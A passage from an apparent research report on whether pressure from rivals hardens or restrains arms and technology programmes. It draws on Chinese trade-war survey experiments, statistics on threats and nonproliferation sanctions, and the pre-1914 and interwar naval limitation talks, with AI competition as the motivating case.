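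Chinese opinion was therefore sensitive to costs, but the losses took time to affect it. Yue found a similar shift in more than 500,000 posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. As the dispute escalated, discussion moved away from China's resolute stance and towards the economy and the prospect of a settlement.

The comparison between reputation and losses is weaker evidence than a simple difference between groups, because Yue could randomly assign the outcomes but not people's beliefs about them. Someone who thinks standing firm is good for China's reputation may also approve of the government for other reasons. The experiment also compares standing firm with backing down after American pressure had begun, so it can't show whether the tariffs increased support for the Chinese policies Washington objected to.

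In another part of the dissertation, Yue compared surveys from before and after the 2012 confrontation over the Diaoyu Islands and the trade war. Hostility towards foreigners rose moderately, but attachment to the nation was largely stable and general support for the political system did not change. The disputes therefore seem to have done little to make people less critical of Chinese leaders.

### Tariffs and technology

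*Public responses to foreign protectionism* (Steinberg and Tan, 2022) reports three experiments run in China between April 2019 and May 2021, each with around 3,000 internet users. Some respondents read a short reminder that the United States had raised its trade barriers. All respondents then said whether China should raise or lower its own, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher numbers meant more open trade.

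| Survey | Average without reminder | Change with reminder | Wanted higher barriers, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 6.6 | about −0.7 | 13% → 26% |
| July–August 2019 | about 4.3 | −0.7 | 53% → 68% |
| April–May 2021 | 4.5 | −0.9 | 52% → 70% |

The effect was similar under Donald Trump and Joe Biden, and in calm and tense periods. Most respondents had probably heard of the trade war, so the reminder mainly brought it to mind. Real events may have had a larger effect than the reminder. Between the first two surveys, the United States raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese exports and effectively barred American businesses from dealing with the telecommunications company Huawei. Over those months, support for open trade fell by about two points even among people who saw no reminder. Differences in the make-up of the two samples do not explain the fall, but other events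 of that spring and summer might.

American barriers raised support for Chinese ones, which appears to be a backfire in opinion, but several of the results fit poorly with wounded national pride as the main reason. In the second survey, some respondents read that the United States had singled China out, and others read that it had raised barriers against all its major trading partners. Being singled out would probably hurt national pride more, yet the averages were 3.50 and 3.64 respectively, a difference that could easily be chance.

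In the third survey, Steinberg and Tan also asked about trade with the United States specifically. The reminder lowered support for trade with the United States by only 0.17 points, compared with 0.9 for trade in general. They estimate that the wish to retaliate against the United States explains about 9% of the overall shift. Asking the questions in a different order might have raised this estimate, though they think it would still have been under 40%. Support for trade with the United States started very low, at 2.6, so it had less room to fall.

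They suggest that most of the shift was a general loss of faith in openness. People whom one partner has treated badly may become less cooperative with everyone, or may conclude, even without resentment, that depending on foreign markets is dangerous.

The reaction appeared in Argentina as well as China. In December 2019, shortly after Trump announced higher tariffs on Argentine steel and aluminium, Steinberg and Tan ran a similar experiment in a nationwide survey of 1,216 people. Telling respondents about the tariffs reduced the share who favoured freer trade by 7.6 percentage points.

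A reminder of shared rules softened the response in China in the second survey. One group read about the American barriers and was also told that countries which raised tariffs in return would violate the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), to which China belongs. Their support for open trade was 0.4 points higher than that of people who read only about the barriers, which offset more than half of the drop in support that the barriers had caused. In the first survey, only mentioning that China was a WTO member made little difference to people who had also read about American protectionism. This thin evidence suggests that those making a demand may do better to cite an obligation the target has already accepted than to rely on their own wishes.

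Steinberg and Tan added parallel experiments on technology to their first two surveys. Respondents who were reminded of US restrictions on high-technology products were much less likely to favour technology cooperation with foreign firms. These restrictions are closer to the case of AI than steel tariffs are, but opposition to foreign partners does not imply support for a larger programme at home. A country that works alone might spend more on research, or it might spend the same and progress more slowly.

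Their respondents were younger and better educated than the average Chinese citizen. This may not matter much, because older, poorer and less educated people within the sample generally reacted similarly. A bigger limitation here is that the experiments tested reminders of tariffs and restrictions, so their results are about denial and economic punishment rather than requests.

Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025), in *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, ran an online experiment that randomly assigned Chinese internet users to reminders of either US–China competition in AI or US sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share their personal data with private companies. AI companies could use such data.

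If people did share more data, Chinese companies would have more to build their systems with, so this result bears more directly on the size of a programme than most of the others. Lee and colleagues think nationalism is the likely reason, because the increase was more likely among men and university graduates. This evidence is indirect, since those groups may differ in other ways, such as how much they know about AI. The reminders also strengthened respondents' belief that data is a key input for Chinese companies competing in AI, which could lead someone to share data without feeling insulted.

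One of the two reminders was about competition, which would exist even without outside pressure on China. Neither involved a foreign government asking China to slow its AI work. People may also be more careful about sharing personal data when a company actually asks for it than when a researcher asks whether they would share it.

The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports a survey of 2,506 Chinese adults that the center conducted with Emory University between October 2025 and January 2026. Respondents said how they wanted their government to respond to export controls, but the survey had no experimental comparison. If the United States started a trade war, 62% said they would want China to retaliate even at the expense of its own economy.

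If American restrictions on chip exports continued, 40% of respondents preferred that China restrict exports of rare earths, the metals for which many manufacturers depend on China. Another 35% preferred more investment in China's semiconductor industry, 21% getting around the restrictions through third countries, and 4% negotiating.

The Carter Center interprets the first choice as partly an expression of frustration, because respondents ranked harming the United States above helping China's own industry. China had restricted rare earths in 2025 and then obtained a truce, so respondents may instead have chosen what they thought had worked. The four answers add up to 100%, which suggests that each person picked one. Someone who chose rare earths might well favour more investment too, so the share who want a larger chip industry may be higher than 35%.

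### From opinions to programmes

Even a large shift in opinion might not change a programme. Respondents in the American experiment on provocation became more willing to risk war to defend their country's access to a sea, but they did not say that the United States should buy more aircraft. Much of the evidence on resolve is similar, and is more relevant to defiance than to backfire.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese leaders pay attention to public opinion on trade. Steinberg and Tan note that in 2018 the government asked for public comments on how to respond to Trump's tariff threats, and that when it retaliated, it said the public supported it. But a government that had already decided to retaliate would probably have claimed public support anyway.

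Yue provides firmer evidence that public anger can have material effects. He found that during disputes between 2008 and 2019, Chinese imports from the other country fell more sharply when there were large protests and consumer boycotts. Regional differences in nationalism during the 2012 island dispute also affected imports and direct investment from Japan. Yue argues that the Chinese state mobilised some of this nationalism for its own purposes, so public anger was partly a product of government policy. Still, shoppers and firms can act on their anger themselves, while people who want more missiles depend on the government to act. Commercial AI may fall between these two cases, because companies depend on customers, investors and data as well as on the state.

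Officials may not react as the public does. Cebul and colleagues cite research finding that policy elites tend to be more patient than ordinary citizens and better at anticipating an opponent's moves. They repeated their analysis on the respondents who most resembled such elites and got similar results. But these respondents were private citizens giving advice in an imaginary crisis, with no careers or budgets at stake.

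Another problem is that respondents usually answer within minutes of reading about an insult or a tariff, while a weapons programme takes years. The balance that Yue measured changed considerably in five months. A survey taken in the first week of a dispute might find strong support for defiance that later fades as losses accumulate. It might also miss a slower reaction, such as a growing belief that dependence on foreign suppliers is unsafe.

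Surveys also cannot easily compare public demands with private ones, because researchers have to tell citizens about a demand to measure their reaction, and then it is no longer secret from them. Gottfried and Trager could vary how a Russian leader spoke in public, but they could not test what happens when an ambassador makes the same request and the public never finds out. That would require studying the officials who received the request.

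### Whether answers given in China are candid

Chinese respondents may worry about who will see their answers, or may give the answer that sounds patriotic. Random assignment protects against some of the resulting bias. If people in every group exaggerate their support for the government's position by the same amount, the exaggeration cancels out when researchers compare the groups. But if the story changes how much people exaggerate, the comparison will still be biased.

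Suppose that half of the people in each group truly want higher trade barriers. In the control group, a fifth of the others also claim to want them, so the survey records 60% support. In the second group, a reminder of American tariffs makes people feel more pressure to give a patriotic answer, and two-fifths of the others claim to want the barriers, so the survey records 70%. The researchers would find a ten-point effect even though nobody had changed their mind.

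Several findings suggest that Chinese respondents do not merely repeat official views. Yue found that social media discussion during the trade war differed considerably from official messages. Steinberg and Tan checked whether propaganda could explain their results. If it did, heavy news consumers should have been more protectionist and reacted more strongly to the reminders. But among people who saw no reminder, heavier news consumers were more supportive of trade in two of the three surveys. News consumption also generally made little difference to how people reacted to the reminders, except that heavy news consumers reacted more strongly to the second survey's reminder that the United States had singled China out.

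However, these checks address media influence more than fear, since someone who rarely reads the news may still know which answer is safer. The direction of any bias is also unclear from official coverage. During the first and third surveys, articles about trade in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's national newspaper, consistently supported free trade. During the second, they supported both retaliation and open trade. A cautious respondent who followed the paper closely had no obvious reason to demand higher barriers in general.

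Researchers can reduce the pressure by hiding individual answers. One method is to show respondents a list of statements and ask only how many they agree with. A random half see one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who agree with it. The method needs large samples because the other statements add noise.

Self-censorship probably affects some answers less than others. Only 4% of the Carter Center's respondents chose negotiation as the answer to chip restrictions, but they had little reason to hide a preference for talks, because China negotiated with the United States through much of 2025. The low figure more likely reflects how they ranked negotiation against the other three options than a fear of choosing it.

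## Statistical studies of coercion across many countries

Surveys of citizens give only indirect evidence of what a government will do when a rival asks it to cap a programme. Cross-national studies examine what governments did, often over several decades. Their drawback is that demands are not randomly assigned. Those making demands usually choose their targets based partly on how they expect them to respond.

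The simplest of these studies count how many demands the targets accepted. This gives a success rate but does not show what the targets would have done without the demands. Researchers can estimate that better by comparing states that had a lot to lose from defying the sender with states that had little to lose, including states the sender never punished. They can also compare how governments respond to the same request from different senders.

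### Military threats since 1918

Sechser's dataset covers 210 military threats between November 1918 and 2001. He counts a threat as a success only if the target complied in full, meaning that it voluntarily did the main substance of what the challenger demanded. By this standard, 87 threats (41.4%) succeeded. Partial compliance counts as a failure, so a government that gave up half of a disputed territory would be counted the same as one that gave up nothing.

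Sechser thinks that few of the 87 targets would have given in without a threat, because a challenger is unlikely to threaten force over something the target already meant to give up. He knows of no such case in his data. If he is right, threats of force worked fairly often, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pressure generally hardens its targets. The other 123 threats failed at least partly, and any that backfired are included in that number but not identified.

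Few of these cases resemble a rival asking for restraint in an arms race. About 59% of the episodes involved demands for territory and 47% involved demands for a change of policy; some involved both. The policy demands ranged from lowering import tariffs to admitting weapons inspectors. Both states were major powers in only 20 of the 242 pairs of challenger and target.

Sechser also compared success rates under different conditions:

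| Condition | Threats that won full compliance |
|---|---|
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 59 of 163 (36%) |
| Challenger spent less | 28 of 47 (60%) |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 6 of 33 (18%) |
| Challenger had no such advantage | 81 of 177 (46%) |
| Challenger mobilised troops or made another show of force | 81 of 162 (50%) |
| No show of force | 6 of 48 (13%) |

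Stronger challengers did worse. Sechser argues that yielding to a powerful state does more damage to the target's reputation, so the target has more reason to stand firm. There are other possible explanations. Some targets may give way to a strong state before it makes any threat, leaving only the stubborn ones in the data. A weak state may also threaten only when it wants something small and expects to get it. Sechser treats these comparisons as preliminary because they do not adjust for other differences between the cases.

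Threats accompanied by shows of force succeeded four times as often as those without, whereas they should have failed more often if the displays mainly offended targets. However, challengers may mobilise mostly over the issues they care about most. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a study of American presidents' threats and mobilisations since 1970, casts doubt on the idea that such costly signals explain why threats succeed. It also casts doubt on theories about reputation and assurances, although Cebul and colleagues' survey supported the importance of assurances.

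### Why imposed sanctions can look useless

A government thinking of starting a weapons programme can often guess how other countries will react. If it expects sanctions and could not withstand them, it may drop the idea before any are imposed. The states that are sanctioned are therefore mostly those that expected sanctions and went ahead anyway. Because of this selection effect, sanctioned states are likely to be ones that will not yield.

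Suppose that 100 states want a nuclear weapon, and a large trading partner threatens to sanction any that tries to build one. Eighty give up because of the threat. The 20 most determined start building, the partner sanctions them, and three then stop. The policy has led 83 of the 100 states to give up, but a study of only the sanctioned states would find a success rate of 3 in 20, or 15%.

That calculation assumes that all 80 would have gone ahead without the threat. Some may have had only a passing interest in the weapon, in which case the threat had less effect than the calculation implies.

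| How many of the 80 would have built without the threat | Programmes stopped, out of those that would have existed | Success rate among sanctioned states |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 83 of 100 (83%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| 20 | 23 of 40 (58%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| 0 | 3 of 20 (15%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

The last column is the same in every row, so imposed sanctions can have a low success rate whether a policy stops most programmes or hardly any.

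It can also hide a backfire. If five of the 20 states had wanted no weapon until the threat offended them, a list of sanctioned states would not distinguish them from the other 15. On the other hand, the 20 probably include the governments that feel most strongly about foreign interference, so their anger would be a poor guide to how the other 80 felt.

### The prospect of nuclear sanctions

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argued that something like this had happened with nuclear weapons. He used a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and his own dataset of American sanctions against nuclear programmes. In the late 1970s, Congress passed legislation that made the threat of such sanctions credible. If the prospect of sanctions deters, it should have deterred mainly states that depended on the United States for trade, aid or military protection.

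Miller found that dependent states were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the policy changed. New programmes also became rarer overall. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a short profile from Brown University, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple had done so since. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) concludes that deterrence by sanctions largely explains the decline.

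The sanctions that the United States did impose have a much poorer record. In Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), a published discussion of Miller's later book, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann notes that they succeeded against only three of 22 programmes already under way, or about 14%. Miller argues that this is because only insulated, inward-looking regimes have pursued the bomb since the late 1970s, and these had little American trade or aid to lose. Fuhrmann compares judging sanctions policy by these cases to judging a speed limit by the number of tickets the police write, which leaves out the drivers who slowed down.

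Imposed sanctions can still work when a government has misjudged them. It may have thought sanctions unlikely, as South Korea and Taiwan could have when they began their programmes, before the American laws were passed. Or it may have expected sanctions from one country and faced them from many.

Other changes in the 1970s could explain part of the decline. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970. Miller took account of whether each state had ratified it and found a similar pattern. But Fuhrmann points out that the treaty may have changed expectations even for states that had not joined, and that it came so close in time to the American laws that their effects are hard to separate statistically. Julia Macdonald, another contributor to the discussion, raises the same problem with the Nuclear Suppliers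 Group, whose members began to restrict nuclear exports in the mid-1970s. Some states that appear to have been deterred may therefore have been unable to get the technology they needed. But both changes also affected states that did not depend on the United States, so they do not obviously explain why dependence came to matter more.

Comparing dependent states with independent ones could also mislead if the American threat provoked some independent states into starting programmes. This would widen the gap between the two groups even if the threat deterred no one. It is unlikely to be the main explanation, because new programmes became rarer overall, but a few such cases could go unnoticed.

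Miller's findings are good evidence that a threat can lead to restraint without an open confrontation. The American laws set a general rule in advance, so a government could quietly drop its plans without appearing to give in to a demand addressed to it. In terms of the earlier model, its honour cost, H, was probably low. When a named rival is publicly told to stop a programme already under way, it cannot comply without appearing to give in.

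Miller argues that inducements stop programmes less effectively than sanctions do. Andrew Coe replies that a reward should work as well as a punishment if it is large enough and depends on compliance. In his view, American inducements failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to receive the benefits whether or not they stopped. Unconditional restraint by a sender has the same weakness, since the target benefits even if it doesn't comply.

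Punishment also has to be conditional. Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful sanctions relief once a government has struck a bargain. He adds that the sender may sometimes have to lift sanctions imposed over other disputes, because otherwise a state that gives up its nuclear programme may be little better off.

Miller's statistics end in 2000, and the threat may have weakened since. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue that a less favourable balance of power, political polarisation at home and reduced American legitimacy are making US nonproliferation policy less effective. The behaviour of American partners still fits Miller's account. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes that the United States has not had to sanction a partner government for pursuing nuclear weapons since the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998. But partners might also have forgone nuclear weapons because they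 felt safe without them.

Jacob (2023), in *Understanding Nuclear Restraint*, looked more closely at the programmes in Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran. Jacob found that sanctions sometimes played a significant intermediary role in ending a programme, by limiting its resources or changing the government's motives for having it. However, four cases are too few to show how often either happens, and the study concentrates on states that did hold back.

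### Criticism from partners and rivals

Governments also make many demands without making threats. In the Universal Periodic Review, a United Nations process that began in 2008, governments examine each other's human rights records and recommend changes. The state under review must say publicly which recommendations it accepts, and it then has about four and a half years to act on them before its next review.

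Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, analysed more than 40,000 of these recommendations. They measured the ties between the governments giving and receiving each recommendation by geopolitical affinity, military alliances, arms trade and aid. States criticised their partners more gently than they criticised others, but they accepted criticism from partners more often than substantively identical criticism from governments with weaker ties to them.

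One would expect this if states discount whatever a rival proposes. Terman and Voeten put more weight on the value of the relationship. Governments expect criticism from enemies and can dismiss it, but a partner that criticises risks the relationship, which suggests that it cares about the issue. The target may then give way to avoid losing the partner's support. Another possible reason is that governments can encourage their friends to recommend things they are already happy to accept.

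A state can accept a recommendation without changing its policy, and Terman and Voeten say their findings cannot determine the effect on human rights practices. They also do not compare a rival's criticism with silence. The study suggests that rivals are less likely than partners to win agreement, but a state that rejects a rival's recommendation may simply carry on as before.

Terman makes the stronger claim in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that shaming can backfire. She told the University of Chicago that in many cases it "incites a backlash, provoking resistance and worsening human rights practices".

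This is difficult to show statistically. According to the University of Chicago's summary of Terman's argument, shaming is most common where it is least likely to work. Criticism and worsening abuse could therefore be correlated across countries even if the criticism had no effect. Rivals also raise different subjects. In research on the same UN reviews, Terman found that adversaries were more likely to shame each other on sensitive issues that undermine the target government's status and legitimacy.

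This limits how far the findings apply to weapons. A government told to release its political opponents may fear losing power. A request to build fewer missiles usually gives it less reason for that fear and so should provoke less resistance, unless leaders have staked their prestige on the programme.

### Private requests and demands never made

These studies can include only demands that someone recorded. More than 90% of the episodes in Sechser's collection appear in a news source from the time, such as the *New York Times*. This may be because most threats of force were public, but historians are also more likely to find public threats than private ones.

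The missing cases could change the success rate considerably. If 50 private threats had worked unnoticed outside the two governments, adding them to Sechser's data would raise the rate from 41% to 53%. If all 50 had failed, it would fall to 33%. More of the missing threats probably worked than failed, since governments tend to keep quiet about private concessions, but nobody knows how many threats are missing.

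Other widely used datasets include only disputes that led to military action or a heightened risk of war, so, as Sechser notes, they may overlook threats that worked immediately. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* draws on more than 124,000 archival documents, which can reveal threats that newspapers missed. However, it covers only American presidents and military threats, so it would not include an ambassador's quiet request to slow a research programme.

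Demands that governments never made are harder still to study. A government may make no demand because it expects an angry refusal, so the most easily offended targets may receive fewer demands. The record would then make demands look less provocative than they are. But a government may also make no demand because the target has already held back in expectation of one, and leaving those cases out makes pressure look less effective than it is. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

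## Naval limitation before the two world wars

Archives can supply some of the evidence that datasets lack, because they record which ships planners meant to order before anyone objected and what governments told each other in private. Historians have documented two naval cases in this detail. Between 1906 and 1914, British governments repeatedly asked Germany to slow its battleship building but never obtained an agreement. In 1922, Japan signed a treaty that limited its battleship tonnage to three-fifths of that allowed to either Britain or the United States. Japan kept to the limit for more than a decade, then left the treaty.

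### British cuts and a British request

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, whose ten heavy guns outclassed every earlier battleship, including Britain's own. Britain and Germany then measured their rivalry in capital ships of the new type, meaning battleships and the faster battlecruisers. The Liberal government that took office in December 1905 inherited a plan to build four a year, but it cut battleship orders (Ross 2004, *Dreadnought*). In July 1906 it announced three ships for that year and two for the next, with a third to follow if the coming peace conference at The Hague failed to agree on limits. Britain therefore demanded an agreement in return for only part of the cut.

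| Programme year | Britain ordered | Germany ordered | Main steps shortly before or during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | 4 | 0 | Liberals take office |
| 1906–07 | 3 | 2 | British cut |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 | British article on limits; German refusal |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 | Second British cut; German navy law amendment |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 | Naval scare in Britain |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 | |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 | Agadir crisis |
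| 1912–13 | 4 | 2 | Haldane's visit; German amendment; first "holiday" offer |
| 1913–14 | 5 | 3 | Second and third offers |
| 1914–15 (planned) | 4 | 2 | |

The table leaves out ships that British dominions and colonies paid for. The German orders up to 1913–14 total 26, the same as in 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015).

In March 1907 the prime minister, Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, published an article in the *Nation*, a Liberal weekly, urging the Hague conference to discuss limits. He also wrote that Britain should keep its naval lead because the whole world recognised it as non-aggressive. The *Spectator* (1907), a London weekly that shared his aims, argued that he would have done better to say nothing. It said that Germany now had to choose between giving up its ambitions and looking like the enemy of peace, and that the proposal amounted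 to asking other countries to guarantee British supremacy.

On 30 April the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told the Reichstag, the German parliament, that Germany would take no part in the discussion. He said it was impossible to subject Germany to pressure, "even to moral pressure". Ernst Bassermann, who led the National Liberals, had already declared that Germany would not let others dictate its armaments. Even a speaker for the Radicals, on the left of German liberalism, called the suggestion a diplomatic means of weakening Germany.

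These statements clearly express nationalist resistance, but pride can't be the whole explanation, because other governments were also unenthusiastic. Russian officials were organising against the proposal by mid-March, according to the New Zealand Herald's *The Hague Conference* (1907), and Russian newspapers gave German chauvinism as the reason. In July, the Auckland Star's *The Hague Conference* (1907) reported that France regarded the question as academic.

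### What the 1908 amendment owed to London

In 1908 Germany amended its naval programme to build four capital ships a year instead of three. The amendment shortened the official service life of a battleship from 25 years to 20, so replacements fell due sooner. The timing is consistent with a backfire. Campbell-Bannerman's article came out in March 1907, politicians from several German parties then complained of British dictation, and the government produced its bill that November.

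Other causes explain the extra ship at least as well. *Dreadnought* had made Germany's older battleships nearly useless against a modern fleet, a good reason to replace them early. Alfred von Tirpitz, the navy secretary, had long been working towards a fleet whose ships would be replaced automatically by law, and under the existing laws the building rate would eventually have fallen to two ships a year. The Reichstag election of January 1907, held before the article appeared, had strengthened the parties that supported Bülow on armaments. In August 1907 Britain settled its disputes with Russia, which left Germany more isolated.

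The article may have given the bill's supporters a useful argument, but the Reichstag would probably have passed the bill anyway. The case that the article backfired would be much stronger if Tirpitz had ruled out a fourth ship before March 1907 and then changed his mind.

Britain's unilateral cuts did no better. In 1908–09 it ordered two capital ships, its fewest of the period, while Germany ordered four. This is weak evidence that restraint invites a rival to catch up, because British naval spending still rose, from £31.25 million in 1907–08 to £32.18 million the next year, according to the Churchill Archives Centre's *Exercise 4*. Campbell-Bannerman's ministers were also assuring the public that the navy's striking power was growing. German law fixed ship numbers years ahead, so one year of low British orders did not require Berlin to decide anything.

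In 1909 Britain panicked over fears that Germany was secretly speeding up its naval construction, and parliament authorised eight capital ships. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, states that Britain would have cancelled four of them if Germany had agreed to negotiate an end to the naval race. Britain wanted a 60% lead in capital ships, but Tirpitz would concede only a ratio of four to three. Britain had laid down all eight ships by May 1910. Germany continued at four a year, as its law provided, so the British threat did not visibly raise or lower the German building rate.

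### Haldane's visit and the naval holiday

The next German naval increase followed the Agadir crisis of 1911, when Britain publicly backed France over Morocco. Tirpitz used German anger at the outcome to ask for six additional ships, but the new chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, and the treasury resisted, and the 1912 amendment added only three. In *England and the German Fleet*, Tirpitz (1920) treated the crisis as the most unfortunate event in Anglo-German relations, although it had helped him get more ships. Foreign pressure contributed to a larger navy in this case, but the pressure was over Morocco, not warships.

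The amendment was already in preparation when Richard Haldane, the British war minister, visited Berlin on 8 and 9 February 1912. Britain wanted a substantial reduction in the German programme, while Germany wanted support for its colonial ambitions and a promise of British neutrality in a future European war. Neither got what it wanted. 1914-1918-online argues that talks like these had no chance of success, because each side rejected any agreement that would put it at a disadvantage and Tirpitz could veto an agreement in Germany.

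On 18 March 1912, Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, told parliament that Britain would build two capital ships for every one that Germany added to its programme, but would reduce its own programme if Germany did the same. If Germany dropped the three ships it planned for 1913, Britain would drop its five. He stressed that this "naval holiday" needed no negotiation and would not restrict either country's sovereignty. He repeated the offer in March and October 1913, when it covered four British ships and two German ones.

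Maurer (2014), a historian at the US Naval War College, describes the German response. Kaiser Wilhelm II politely replied that a holiday was possible only between allies, but privately called the speech arrogant. In February 1914 he complained that England was protesting against his right to decide how much sea power Germany needed. He evidently saw the offer as an attack on German sovereignty, although Churchill had taken care to say it wasn't. The British ambassador, Sir Edward Goschen, reported that almost all German newspapers disapproved of the October speech.

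Tirpitz, however, worried that the offers were helping his opponents. In late spring 1913 he complained that the tax burden and the general wish for an understanding with England would help Churchill's plans, and that the Reichstag was no longer as hostile to a naval holiday. The Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases, had become the largest party in January 1912. Two successive treasury secretaries also wanted to spend less on ships, and one resigned over the issue. Tirpitz was well placed to judge whether Churchill was strengthening the naval lobby, although he may have exaggerated the danger to rally his own supporters.

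Germany ordered three capital ships in 1913 and planned two for 1914, in line with the 1912 amendment. Maurer's account mentions no ship that Tirpitz added in response to Churchill. The Kaiser pressed for more ships in the spring of 1914, but by then Tirpitz thought further construction would only help Churchill keep Britain ahead. Churchill's demands met with defiance, but there is no good evidence that they led Germany to build more ships.

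In February 1913 Tirpitz even moved slightly towards the British position, telling a Reichstag committee that he could accept a ratio of 16 to 10 in dreadnoughts, close to the lead he had refused in 1909. As Mental Floss points out, he was conceding less than it seemed, because Churchill's ratio had not counted ships that the dominions might build. By then Britain had ordered more capital ships than Germany for four years running, which probably did more to change Tirpitz's mind than any request. Goschen thought a determined British building programme would influence Germany far more than the offers did.

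The German refusals helped Churchill at home. Many Liberals hated naval spending, and he told his colleagues that putting his proposals to Tirpitz would help him deal with their opposition. Goschen suspected that the Germans disliked the offer partly because Britain could later remind them that they had turned it down. A rejected demand can therefore help the sender protect or enlarge its own programme, even if the target does not change its programme.

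Historians disagree about how serious Churchill's proposed naval holiday was. Maurer thinks Churchill meant it and blames Germany's refusal to compromise for its failure. A. J. P. Taylor thought that probably nobody but Churchill took it seriously. If Taylor was right, the offers are a weak test of what a serious proposal could have achieved, but they still show how Germany reacted to repeated public demands.

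### Why Japan accepted three-fifths

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building large new battleships. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries stop building, scrap some of their ships and keep their capital-ship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. The offer carried a threat because, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, President Warren Harding intended to race the other powers in shipbuilding if they refused.

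Tokyo had reason to resent the terms. A rival had announced them publicly and without warning, and they ranked Japan below two Western powers. The Japanese navy had also insisted since 1907 that it needed 70% of American strength. Sadao Asada explains in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer 1994) that Japanese planners believed the American fleet needed at least a three-to-two advantage to cross the Pacific and defeat Japan. Tirpitz had used the same ratio to judge his chances against the British in the North Sea. In both disputes, one side wanted a ratio above three to two and the other wanted one below it.

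| Proposal | Size of the stronger fleet if the weaker is 1 |
|---|---|
| British terms for Germany, 1909 | 1.60 |
| Tirpitz's terms, 1909 | 1.33 |
| American terms for Japan, 1921 | 1.67 |
| Japanese navy's demand, 1921 | 1.43 |
| Three-to-two rule | 1.50 |

So an admiral who cared nothing for honour still had a reason to resist the difference between 60% and 70%.

Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, nevertheless accepted 60% almost at once. He had himself drawn up the "eight-eight" plan for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, but he had told the Japanese parliament in 1919 that Japan could not compete with the United States. Japan was in a postwar recession, and he expected a continued race to ruin its finances. He believed avoiding war with America was the essence of national defence. In return for the lower ratio, he obtained a freeze on fortifications in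 the Philippines and Guam, which made an American offensive near Japan much harder. Another worry, noted in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), was that Japan might be diplomatically isolated if it stayed away from the conference.

His chief naval adviser, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji (no relation), disagreed with him completely. Kato Kanji thought a sovereign country was entitled to equality, so 70% was already a concession. He called the proposal an unequal treaty and an unbearable humiliation, and cabled his objections to Tokyo without the minister's knowledge. The minister had already secured the approval of the government and of Admiral Togo, the hero of Japan's 1905 victory over Russia. On the day Japan accepted, witnesses saw Kato Kanji in tears, shouting that for him war with America had begun.

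### Under the limit

Japan kept ten capital ships under the treaty and laid down no new battleship until 1937, after the treaty expired. This was a real change from the eight-eight plan, although Kato Tomosaburo had already recognised that Japan could not afford to complete it.

Some of the competition moved to other kinds of ships. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and it did not restrict destroyers or submarines. Kato Kanji's followers planned to use large submarines to wear down the American fleet on its way across the Pacific. By the time of the London conference in 1930, Japan's cruisers, destroyers and submarines together came to 74% of American strength, and its heavy cruisers alone to more than 80%. Counting only battleships would therefore overstate how much the treaty restrained the Japanese navy.

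Resentment also grew among officers. The Naval Academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the previous one, and three of the young officers involved in a political assassination in May 1932 came from the classes affected by the cuts. Kato Tomosaburo died in August 1923, just after his opponents had pushed through a defence policy that named the United States as the chief hypothetical enemy. Kato Kanji later commanded the fleet and put it through dangerous night exercises to make up for the inferior ratio. After a double collision among four cruisers caused 120 casualties in August 1927, he told his commanders that they needed more such training.

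But the navy's hostility to limits did not grow steadily. At the 1927 Geneva conference, Japanese delegates were ready to accept 65% in cruisers and destroyers, but their superiors in Tokyo overruled them, and the talks collapsed over an Anglo-American dispute. In 1928 a navy committee concluded that the Washington treaty was on the whole advantageous to Japan. It reasoned that Japan could never outbuild the United States or Britain, so it gained from a treaty that limited them. It also insisted on 70% for auxiliary ships.

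### London and the right of command

At the 1930 London conference, Japan asked for 70% of American auxiliary tonnage overall, 70% in heavy cruisers and 78,000 tons of submarines. The compromise gave it 69.75% overall, 60% in heavy cruisers and 52,700 tons of submarines, equal to the American allowance. The United States also promised to delay three of its heavy cruisers, which would keep Japan slightly above 70% in that class until 1936. Kato Kanji, now chief of the Naval General Staff, compared the compromise to a pie crust without the filling.

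Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi wanted to save money and keep good relations with Britain and the United States. He told the navy that he would accept the compromise even if it meant losing his office or his life. Japan signed on 22 April 1930.

The dispute then turned from cruisers to the constitution, which gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy and allowed the chiefs of staff to advise him directly. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, Kato Kanji tried to appeal to the emperor to block the treaty, which led to the navy's claim that signing it had violated the emperor's right of command. Opposition politicians made the same charge against Hamaguchi's cabinet, although the emperor had personally urged Hamaguchi to conclude the treaty quickly.

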